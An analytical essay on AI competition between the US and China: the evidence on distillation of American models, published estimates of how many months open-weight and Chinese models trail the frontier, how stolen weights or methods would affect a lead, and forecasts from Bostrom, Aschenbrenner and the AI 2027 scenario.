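### The core of Chinese AI, or a head start?

The agencies infer from the campaigns' size and sophistication that distillation is central to Chinese AI. This inference is weak because a company can use a tool heavily without depending on it. The direct test would be to train the same large model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS says that nobody outside the companies has the necessary data and that the experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

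CNAS still thinks distillation is very important, and offers indirect evidence. Chinese AI companies compete fiercely, so they would be foolish to spend so much effort on something that didn't work. A researcher at Fudan University has said that Chinese companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts". China also has fewer companies than the United States that hire experts to write training data, which suggests that Chinese developers get their data elsewhere.

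Since answers from an API are cheap, the first argument shows only that distillation is worth its cost, not that Chinese companies would be far behind without it. CNAS also acknowledges that the pattern of test scores is ambiguous. Chinese models come closest to American ones in programming and science, which might be easiest to distil, but any company short of compute would also work on those skills first.

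CNAS overstates how much data was involved. In Interconnects, Lambert estimated that the campaigns Anthropic described in February produced 150 to 400 billion tokens, if each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000. CNAS divides this total among the three companies and concludes that each share was larger "by orders of magnitude" than the 6.4 billion tokens Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for R1's supervised training. An equal share would be 8 to 21 times as large, or roughly one order of magnitude. But the shares weren't equal, and DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to only 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than the estimate for R1's supervised training.

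Lambert thought DeepSeek's share in February was too small to matter. But he thought the data MiniMax and Moonshot had collected could meaningfully improve a model, since Olmo 3's comparable dataset had 20 billion tokens. His view of DeepSeek may need revising, because Anthropic says by September DeepSeek was making more exchanges every day than in its entire earlier campaign.

However, more data doesn't guarantee a better student model. Lambert reports that researchers have often seen a student get worse after training on a particular teacher's answers. Teams that publish their full training recipes have struggled to benefit from the strongest teachers, and the best teacher is often an unexpected, smaller model.

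He doubts distillation's importance mainly because reinforcement learning is growing. Most of the compute in this stage of training goes to generating the model's own attempts, which another model's answers can't replace. As companies put more effort into this stage, imitation contributes a smaller share of the final performance.

Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, thinks distilled answers mostly provide a "cold start", meaning enough initial skill for reinforcement learning to begin. A company without a teacher model can have its own model attempt each problem many times, train it on the correct attempts, and repeat. This works but uses more compute. His best evidence is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which had no teacher.

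CNAS in effect replies that a better start makes later training more productive. A model that begins with a rival's help can solve some harder problems from the outset, and so learn from them. A strong teacher model can also judge work that no simple program can check, such as whether a large codebase still works after translation into another programming language. Millidge thinks getting started rarely holds companies back. In his experience, it is harder to build varied practice tasks that a model can't cheat on and to score them reliably.

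DeepSeek's experiments provide some support for both sides. Reinforcement learning alone nearly matched the full recipe on its largest model, but did far worse than distillation on the 32-billion-parameter one. Both experiments involved mathematics, where answers are easy to check, whereas the accusations mostly concern agents that use tools and write software over many steps. Lambert accepts that a rival can gain a lot from a frontier model's answers when entering an unfamiliar field, such as research-level physics problems, where American companies are far ahead.

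Distillation probably does most to shorten a lead when the leader has just demonstrated a skill. It can quickly bring a rival to a reasonable standard in that skill, but the rival then has to do its own reinforcement learning to become equally good. A rival that uses distillation won't necessarily always stay behind. Lambert recalls that one of Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models once outperformed the larger Opus, which he thinks was partly because Anthropic had distilled it so well from Opus.

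Cutting off rivals' access to American models would hurt them less if they had other sources of data. Millidge argues that American companies also "distil", but from people, by paying data firms such as Scale AI and Surge billions of dollars for experts' written solutions. China has plenty of experts too, and its companies prefer American models because they are cheaper and less trouble than hiring experts. CNAS warns that once one Chinese company has learned something from an American model, others can learn it from that company's open weights. This makes distillation more worrying, but it would also make blocking Chinese access to American models less effective.

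Both sides have a stake in this dispute, since Anthropic and OpenAI want to stop competitors from copying them, while Zyphra and Ai2 train on other models' outputs. The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI goes well beyond the public evidence. But Alibaba is unlikely to put up to 3 million questions a day to a rival's model for a negligible benefit. Epoch AI's estimate of a several-fold saving in compute fits the evidence better than either extreme.

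A partial test of how much distillation matters may be under way. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collect by about 90 to 99 percent. After a cut of that size, a campaign as large as Alibaba's at its peak would still collect 30,000 to 300,000 exchanges a day, or a million in three days to five weeks. Distillers can also turn to another company's model, as Zhipu did when Fable 5 proved resistant. If Chinese models still improve as quickly in 2027, it will be unclear from Anthropic's defences alone whether distillation was unimportant or had moved elsewhere.

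## How many months open-weight and Chinese models trail

Estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models between about five weeks and ten months behind the best closed ones. The figures for Chinese models overlap with these because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. All of these lags reflect the followers' own work as well as anything they gained from distillation or other copying.

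### Turning a score into months

Developers keep replacing benchmarks (standard tests) as models master them, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have few useful tests in common. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single scale to get round this. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how. Each model has an ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A computer then finds the values that best predict the scores that models actually got, using a formula of this kind:

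predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 160 should score 73%, and one at 140 should score 27%. Because the benchmarks overlap in difficulty, the scale can cover models from GPT-4 (March 2023, about 126) to GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026, about 159).

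A follower's lag is the time between the leader first reaching a score and the follower matching it. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index that May. OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed K2.6's level on 18 November 2025, with 153.5. K2.6 therefore trailed by 153 days, or five months.

This doesn't show how long the current leader will stay ahead. When K2.6 came out, GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had released on 5 March, had the highest score, at 157.7. Judging by a preliminary score of 155.5, Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K3, still hadn't matched it on 16 July, 133 days (4.4 months) after GPT-5.4 Pro's release.

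The lag can be counted backward, as the months since the leader first reached the follower's current score, or forward, as the months until the follower reaches the leader's current score. The two counts would match if both sides improved at the same steady pace, but the forward count is longer after a sudden improvement by the leader. Published figures nearly always use the backward count, because the forward count isn't known until the follower catches up.

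### Epoch AI's estimates

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, which it rounded to three in its headline. The 90% confidence interval was 1.1 to 5.3 months. For each score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, it measured the time from the first closed model to reach that score to the first open-weight one. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

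Epoch AI repeated the estimate in May 2026 with a different method and got a lag of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it found the best open-weight model available and measured how long it had been since the leading model was no better. With this method, the lag grows by a day every day until a new open-weight model comes out. The average gap in ability was 8 points, compared with 7 in the earlier study. Given the change of method and the wide interval, the rise from 3.5 months to four is very weak evidence that open-weight models were falling further behind.

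Both studies count a statistical tie as catching up, which makes the measured lag shorter. In the 2026 version, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark scores. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if that model beat the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations. If Epoch AI had required the open-weight model to score higher than the closed one, the average lag would have been six months.

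Epoch AI found that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. The study's data ran to December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released that April. According to the May 2026 scores, Kimi K2.5 passed it in January 2026, more than nine months after o3's release.

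Chinese models trailed by seven months and open-weight models by only three or four, though the leading models in both groups are mostly the same. Part of the reason is that Meta's Llama models, which are American, were among the best open-weight models before mid-2024. The study of Chinese models also counts two models as equal only if they are within one ECI point of each other, which is much closer to the strict rule that raises the open-weight lag from four months to six.

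### Cyber skills

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking skills of leading models since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier. The gap was six to ten months in 2025.

The shorter figures come from 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it. AISI also tested models in a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5 in that test, though Opus 4.5 was nearly seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated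 networks than narrow tasks, and it can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of the ECI built from cyber tests. By then, the top open-weight model was GLM-5.3. Because AISI and Barry used different tests, their estimates of four or five months and six or seven months don't show that the lag grew over the summer. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also found GLM-5.2 well behind the strongest closed American models.

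AISI warned that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps it saw from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. If they don't, the lag will grow by a month every month. But a trailing model can already do a lot of damage. Epoch AI's research listing, *Open-weight models*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six versions before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

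### Kimi K3 and what came after it

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, advertising "frontier performance" in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. The model ranked third in the world on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but how far it trailed depends heavily on the index used.

| Index | K3 comes level with | Clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 | Announcement, 16 July | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
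| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Apparently GPT-5.5 | Release of the weights | 95 days (3.1 months) |
| ECI, preliminary | Between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | Announcement, 16 July | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

The first and third rows are scaling01's calculations. The second is from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses the Progress Index because it puts models from different years on a common scale. Moonshot held back the weights at first and planned to publish them by 27 July, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). Counting to the model's announcement instead would shorten Raschka's figure by about eleven days.

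scaling01 trusts the ECI more. By his count, tests of agents and short programming problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and these are K3's strengths. He thinks the index is a good guide to everyday usefulness and a poor one to general ability. On Epoch AI's difficult FrontierMath problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older. Moonshot's own announcement compared models on 35 benchmarks, but none of them tested serious mathematics, cyber skills or very long documents. Even so, K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of them.

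He also estimated the lag by projecting forward. He estimated that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations on 7 April, would score 161 on the ECI. If Moonshot kept improving at its usual pace, it would reach that score in late December 2026, a lag of 8.6 months. Using the overall Chinese trend instead, he got 11 months. Both figures are well above the lag of about five months he found by looking back on the same index.

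Moonshot published the weights of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November, sooner than those trends implied. Raschka found that it matched Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier, on the Progress Index. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December, which puts it about three months behind Moonshot.

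Fable 5.1 scores 166 on the ECI (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If K3.1 Pro matches that score, Moonshot passed Mythos Preview's estimated level in under seven months. But K3 looked worse on the ECI than on Artificial Analysis's indexes, and K3.1 Pro may too.

The leading models had also improved. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new ECI record of 174. Even on the most favourable assumption, K3.1 Pro would trail it by 8 points, the same as the average gap in early 2026. On the Intelligence Index, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. In July, K3 had been only about three points behind Fable 5. The comparison is rough because Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the tests in that index, but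 the gap doesn't look about to close.

### Why the estimates disagree

Two more estimates from 2026 help explain the spread. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Intelligence Index to calculate a lag for each open-weight model that set a new record. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and calculated a lag for roughly every five percentage points of score. Every row below measures the lag from the release of the first leading model at the follower's level.

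| Estimate | Who trails | Test | Clock stops | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models since 2023 | ECI | Follower's release | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Chinese models since 2023 | ECI | Each day in turn | 7 (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models in 2026 | ECI | Each day in turn | 4, or 6 if ties don't count |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Open-weight models | Public benchmarks | Follower's release | 4 to 6 |
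| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Open-weight models | Private benchmarks | Follower's release | 8 to 10 |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Intelligence Index | Follower's release | 3.4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow cyber tasks | Follower's release | 4 to 5 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Follower's release | Nearly 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber version of the ECI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
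| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index | Release of the weights | 2.1 |

The biggest difference between lag estimates within a single study is between those from public and private benchmarks. Anyone can read the questions in a public benchmark, so a developer can train its model on very similar ones, or accidentally on the questions themselves. Open-weight developers seem to do this more than closed ones. If so, the lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks is closer to the truth, and the lag on real work may be longer still.

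The private figure has its own problems, both of which would make the lag look too long. Researchers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes set the models up badly. OpenAI also has access to most of the FrontierMath problems, which could raise its models' scores.

K3 is also a counterexample. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a test of office work, such as making spreadsheets and presentations, that uses completely private data. K3 came second, just behind Fable 5 and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot can't have tuned its model to questions it had never seen, although it could have trained it on similar work. K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8, so a model with the same score could still be a better product. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching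 Up?* (2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, that K3 may beat Fable 5 on their chosen benchmarks, but that they still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work.

Unreleased models make the true lag between laboratories longer than the published lag between releases. The true lag equals the published lag plus the leader's delay before release, minus the rival's delay. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the public got nothing comparable until Fable 5 came out on 9 June, 105 days later. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing in the United States could add about a month to the true lag.

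Delays like this are not new, however. Cloutier and colleagues point out that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release, so longer safety testing can't easily explain why lags have become shorter since then.

### Does the gap open and close?

Cloutier and colleagues argue that a single trend line hides a repeating cycle in which a leading laboratory develops a new kind of model and pulls ahead, then the others work out what it did and catch up. They divide the history into three eras and give each its own set of benchmarks, because tests from one era are too easy for models from the next.

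| Era | Clock starts | Clock stops | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early chatbots | GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | About 17 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview, September 2024 | Updated DeepSeek R1, May 2025 | 8.5 |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 |
| Agents | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 |

They conclude that catch-up time halves with each era. Their figure for the reasoning era is twice the 4.3 months DeepSeek needed to match o1 in competition mathematics, because their benchmarks also cover subjects where the first version of R1 was weaker.

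That pattern rests on three eras and depends heavily on the choice of starting model. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on SemiAnalysis's own benchmarks, and if the third era starts with GPT-5.2, catching up took only about 30% less time than in the reasoning era. The first era could just as well start with GPT-4, which came out in the same month that GPT-3.5 Turbo was released to developers. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models took 14 months to match GPT-4. With both changes, the lags would be 14, 8.5 and 6 months, which is still a decline but a slower one.

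The case for a steady lag comes mostly from the ECI. Epoch AI's average lags of 3.5 and 4 months are close, as are its gaps of 7 and 8 points. scaling01 fitted trend lines to the American and Chinese ECI records and found no date at which China would catch up, but his trend lines for the Intelligence Index crossed in late 2027.

The two views are less opposed than they sound, because an average over several years will look steady even if the gap keeps widening and closing. But analysts disagree about when the gap was wide. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 25 days later. yaroslavvb puts the widest gap on record, 9.8 months, at V3. According to *How far behind are open models?*, the gap was smallest around R1. SemiAnalysis says V3 roughly matched GPT-4o and so closed the gap of the first era.

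Some of this reflects a real difference between the two DeepSeek models, since only R1 was a reasoning model. But yaroslavvb also ranked old models on an index designed for today's hard tests, where the oldest ones score so low that their order is partly noise. Catch-up times seem to have fallen since 2023. But it is a guess that they will keep halving, and on the private benchmarks the gap has grown since R1.

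The lag figures can't establish whether followers catch up by reverse-engineering the leader's advance, as SemiAnalysis says they do. American companies also trail one another, and they don't necessarily catch up by copying. Meta's closed model Muse Spark scored 155.1 on the ECI in April 2026, a level that both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex had reached 62 days earlier.

Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the Anthropic model it matched by 64 days, which is probably too short to be the time Moonshot needed to copy it. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the training run alone took three months. If that is about right, Moonshot was already training K3.1 Pro, or a large part of it, before Anthropic released its model.

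## How long a lead in AI lasts when rivals can copy

A rival several months behind can catch up in a day by stealing the leader's weights, but it will fall behind again unless it can improve the model as fast as the leader does.

### What a theft does to a lead

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A rival is seven months behind when it steals the leader's current weights, so the gap drops to zero. From then on the leader makes a month's worth of progress every month, and the rival makes some fraction of that:

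gap = months since the theft × (1 − rival's speed ÷ leader's speed)

| Rival's speed after the theft | Gap after 6 months | Gap after 14 months | Time until it is seven months behind again |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the leader's | 4.5 months | 10.5 months | About 9 months |
| Half | 3 months | 7 months | 14 months |
| Three-quarters | 1.5 months | 3.5 months | 28 months |
| The same | 0 | 0 | Never |

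If a rival copies the leader's system but then improves at half the leader's speed, it is three months' worth of progress behind after six months. After fourteen months it is seven months behind, as it was before copying. If it improves as fast as the leader, it keeps the ground it gained by copying.

The theft may still have helped a rival that is seven months behind again. If the rival would have moved at half the leader's speed even without the theft, it would have been fourteen months behind by then. The gain disappears only if the rival could have stayed seven months behind without stealing. Many followers probably could, because they can read the leader's papers and train on its model's answers. A company that has just caught up has nobody to copy, so its progress may slow until it is far enough behind to copy again.

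A rival can also steal more than once. If the half-speed rival stole the leader's latest weights every six months, it would never be more than three months behind, and it would trail by a month and a half on average.

A thief gains more from an unreleased model than from a released one. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on figures Anthropic published that December, gives scores on the company's own version of the ECI. An internal model from November scored 186.3, while Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest released model, scored 179.4. Anthropic's best public model had gained 9.5 points between June and November, so at that pace the internal model was nearly four months ahead. A rival seven months behind the public models would gain almost eleven months by stealing it.

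### How much progress fits into four months

Four months of fast progress is a bigger gap than four months of slow progress. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by their *time horizon*. This is the length of task, in terms of how long a skilled person needs for it, that a model completes half the time. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, the leader's horizon is longer than the follower's by this factor:

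factor = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at 196 days, which it rounds to seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it had fallen to about 3.6 months by November.

| Lag | Factor if horizons double every 7 months | Factor if they double every 3.6 months |
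|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 7 months | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 9 months | 2.4 | 5.7 |

The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. A follower four months behind would have a horizon of about 12.5 hours at the current pace of progress, or about 18 hours at the earlier, slower pace. The difference in what the two models can do can therefore grow even if the lag stays at four months for years.

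The doubling time looks fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by at most 10%. The horizons were much less certain and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects every model equally would change the 27 hours but not the factors in the table.

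Doubling an AI's time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Today's leading models have time horizons well past 30 minutes, so a doubling now probably represents more progress than some of the earlier ones did.

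The time horizons also mostly reflect work that a program can check. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A follower may be closer to the leader in judgement than in coding, because the leader hasn't got very far in judgement either.

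### Is the leader speeding up?

Anthropic gave METR access to internal data on its research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. The uncertainty is wide, roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

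Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently believes rivals could gain something just from reading about how Anthropic works.

Critics accept that Anthropic sped up but dispute the reason. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute for their experiments. He uses a model in which

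speed of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling labour alone makes progress about 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both labour and compute makes it twice as fast. By one estimate, counting the extra compute lowers AI's share of the speed-up from METR's figure of 80% to less than half.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist has a different explanation. In a November 2026 post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread, he points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models sped up in this way only in late 2025. He suspects both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, at different times.

 

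Epoch AI mentions a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced a reasoning model within about two weeks of OpenAI announcing o1. If both the rumour and nostalgebraist are right, Anthropic got the method working that quickly but needed about a year to get the full benefit from it.

Google DeepMind gave a more cautious account of its own progress in October 2026, reporting no significant speed-up even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The News International reported that a month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, told an interviewer that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier account.

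If a leader doubles its speed and a rival doesn't, the rival falls behind by an extra month of progress, measured at the old pace, every month. This doesn't seem to have happened to Moonshot, whose lag on Raschka's preferred index fell from 95 days with Kimi K3 to 64 with K3.1 Pro. Rivals can also rent the leaders' coding agents, so they probably get some of the speed-up.

If progress were much faster, even a short lag would be serious. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a hypothetical in which the last century's discoveries arrive ten times as fast, with the first atomic test about 200 days after the discovery of fission. At that pace, a rival seven months behind would lack nearly six years of ordinary progress. But slow experiments and human decisions wouldn't speed up tenfold, and building data centres presumably wouldn't either, so a thief short of chips would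 find that shortage harder to fix in time.

### Compute or methods

Epoch AI argued in April 2026 that compute is the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI thinks copying is unlikely to make up for that difference, partly because the leaders also copy, by reading the followers' papers and hiring their researchers. If a technique doubles everyone's training efficiency, a company with ten times as much compute keeps its tenfold advantage.

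In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. About 32,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed could perform 10^26 operations in three months. Epoch AI expects the leading companies to have single data centres with millions of chips soon.

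OpenAI's models provide some of the best evidence that methods matter. 机器之心 reports that GPT-4o and o1 were equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's index and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 was better than either at predicting text but scored 137, so reinforcement learning raised o1's score more than better pre-training raised GPT-4.5's.

Epoch AI and Kaplan disagree less than they seem, because Kaplan counts the compute in one training run and Epoch AI counts a company's whole budget. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company may need a huge number of experiments to find a recipe that takes fairly little compute to follow.

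Tadepalli's formula gives a rough estimate of how quickly a thief falls behind after stealing a model's weights. Suppose the thief can use the stolen model as a researcher just as well as the leader can, but has a tenth of the leader's research compute. The thief then improves at about 35% of the leader's speed and is seven months behind again after eleven months. With half the leader's compute, it improves at 73% of the leader's speed and takes about 26 months to fall seven months behind. These estimates favor the thief, because running AI researchers also takes compute. But a government could narrow the compute gap by pooling several companies' chips.

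Stolen training methods would instead let a thief get more out of its own compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. At that rate, methods seven months newer than the thief's own would make its compute go about 1.9 times as far. Anthropic has informally estimated that improvements in post-training add another threefold a year, which would raise the figure to 3.6. That would shrink a tenfold disadvantage in compute to about threefold, until the stolen methods went out of date.

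Some methods would be worth less to a thief with few chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations save little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In his hypothetical example, one technique makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. This matters less for the main Chinese companies, since Epoch AI estimates that even DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

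Kaplan's figure alarmed some people who want governments to control AI by monitoring large clusters of chips. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN worried that unmonitored clusters might soon be big enough to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of the models, so the strongest ones may well have used more. If they did, a thief trying to repeat Anthropic's best work would need a larger cluster than the figure implies.

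### Forecasts from 2014 and 2024

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared when different countries acquired strategic technologies such as nuclear bombs, satellites and long-range missiles. The nearest rival usually followed the leader within a few months to a few years. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb 49 months after the United States did. The first American satellite came four months after the first Soviet one, and the first American reached space less than a month after Yuri Gagarin.

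The lags measured for AI so far, from about one month to 14 months, fit his range and are mostly towards the lower end. But his range is so wide that they were likely to fall within it anyway. Some of the short lags in his range also have little to do with copying. For example, the United States was already building its own rockets when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik.

Bostrom mainly compared the lag between rivals with the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A leader two months ahead could finish that transition before anyone else starts if it takes days or weeks, but several rivals will probably go through it together if it takes many years. A doubling of Anthropic's speed is far less than a transition lasting days would require, though Mowshowitz notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

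Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that within a few years, better algorithms would give American laboratories the same advantage as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times as large. But he thought China could easily steal those algorithms, and that the laboratories would leak crucial breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months unless they greatly improved their security. Worse, he thought, China might steal the weights of an AI that could do AI research. He wanted the United States to keep a lead of about two years so that it could slow down for safety at a critical moment, and argued that a lead of only two months would leave it no margin.

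His 24 months ended in June 2026. Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of the kind he feared, and distillation is a much weaker form of copying.

The large American advantage in algorithms hasn't clearly appeared either. If methods improve threefold a year, a tenfold advantage amounts to a lead of about 25 months, and even at ninefold a year it amounts to nearly 13. Chinese companies have mostly trailed by less than that, with less compute, so they can't be very far behind in methods. A theft in 2026 would probably erase months of the American lead, rather than the years Aschenbrenner had expected.

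He was more convincing about tacit knowledge. He argued that Chinese engineers already had the practical skill to carry out large training runs, and that someone could explain the missing recipe "in a one-hour call". DeepSeek's R1 soon supported the first claim. The second is too optimistic, since the ByteDance and Tsinghua team had DeepSeek's published paper and still needed about eight weeks to get its method working properly. But eight weeks is a short delay, so his conclusion that tacit knowledge wouldn't stop China still holds.

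Even a small lead can leave time for some caution. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company would delay pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Six weeks is about two-thirds of the 64 days by which Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed Fable 5.1, though Anthropic's unreleased models give it more room to delay than the public figures suggest.

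### AI 2027 and the case against racing

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes in detail how a model's weights are stolen. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, has a model called Agent-2 that triples the speed of its research on algorithms. China's best company is about six months behind because it lacks chips. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2. By that autumn the Chinese are only about two months behind, and this becomes an argument in Washington against slowing down.

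Several of the scenario's assumptions look reasonable so far. Chinese companies trailed by roughly six months on some measures in 2026, and a thief could copy a file of that size within hours. Mowshowitz thinks research at Anthropic is speeding up several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. The theft is still a guess about the future.

The scenario also shows that a lag in months can be a poor measure of a lead. By the autumn, the Chinese company is fewer months behind OpenBrain than before but much further behind in capability, because OpenBrain's newest AI makes about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. If that pace lasted, two months would bring more than eight years of ordinary progress.

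Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use the possibility of theft to argue that a race to superintelligence defeats itself. They assume, for the sake of argument, that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. If rivals can steal the work, they keep pace and the leader gains little. Tighter security could prevent theft, but rivals would then face total defeat and have a reason to attack the project before it is finished.

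They model the choice as a *trust dilemma*, with made-up payoffs. If both countries hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back is the better choice for a country that thinks its rival will do the same, and with these numbers it only needs to think so with a probability above one in nine:

10p > 2p + 1 × (1 − p), so p > 1/9

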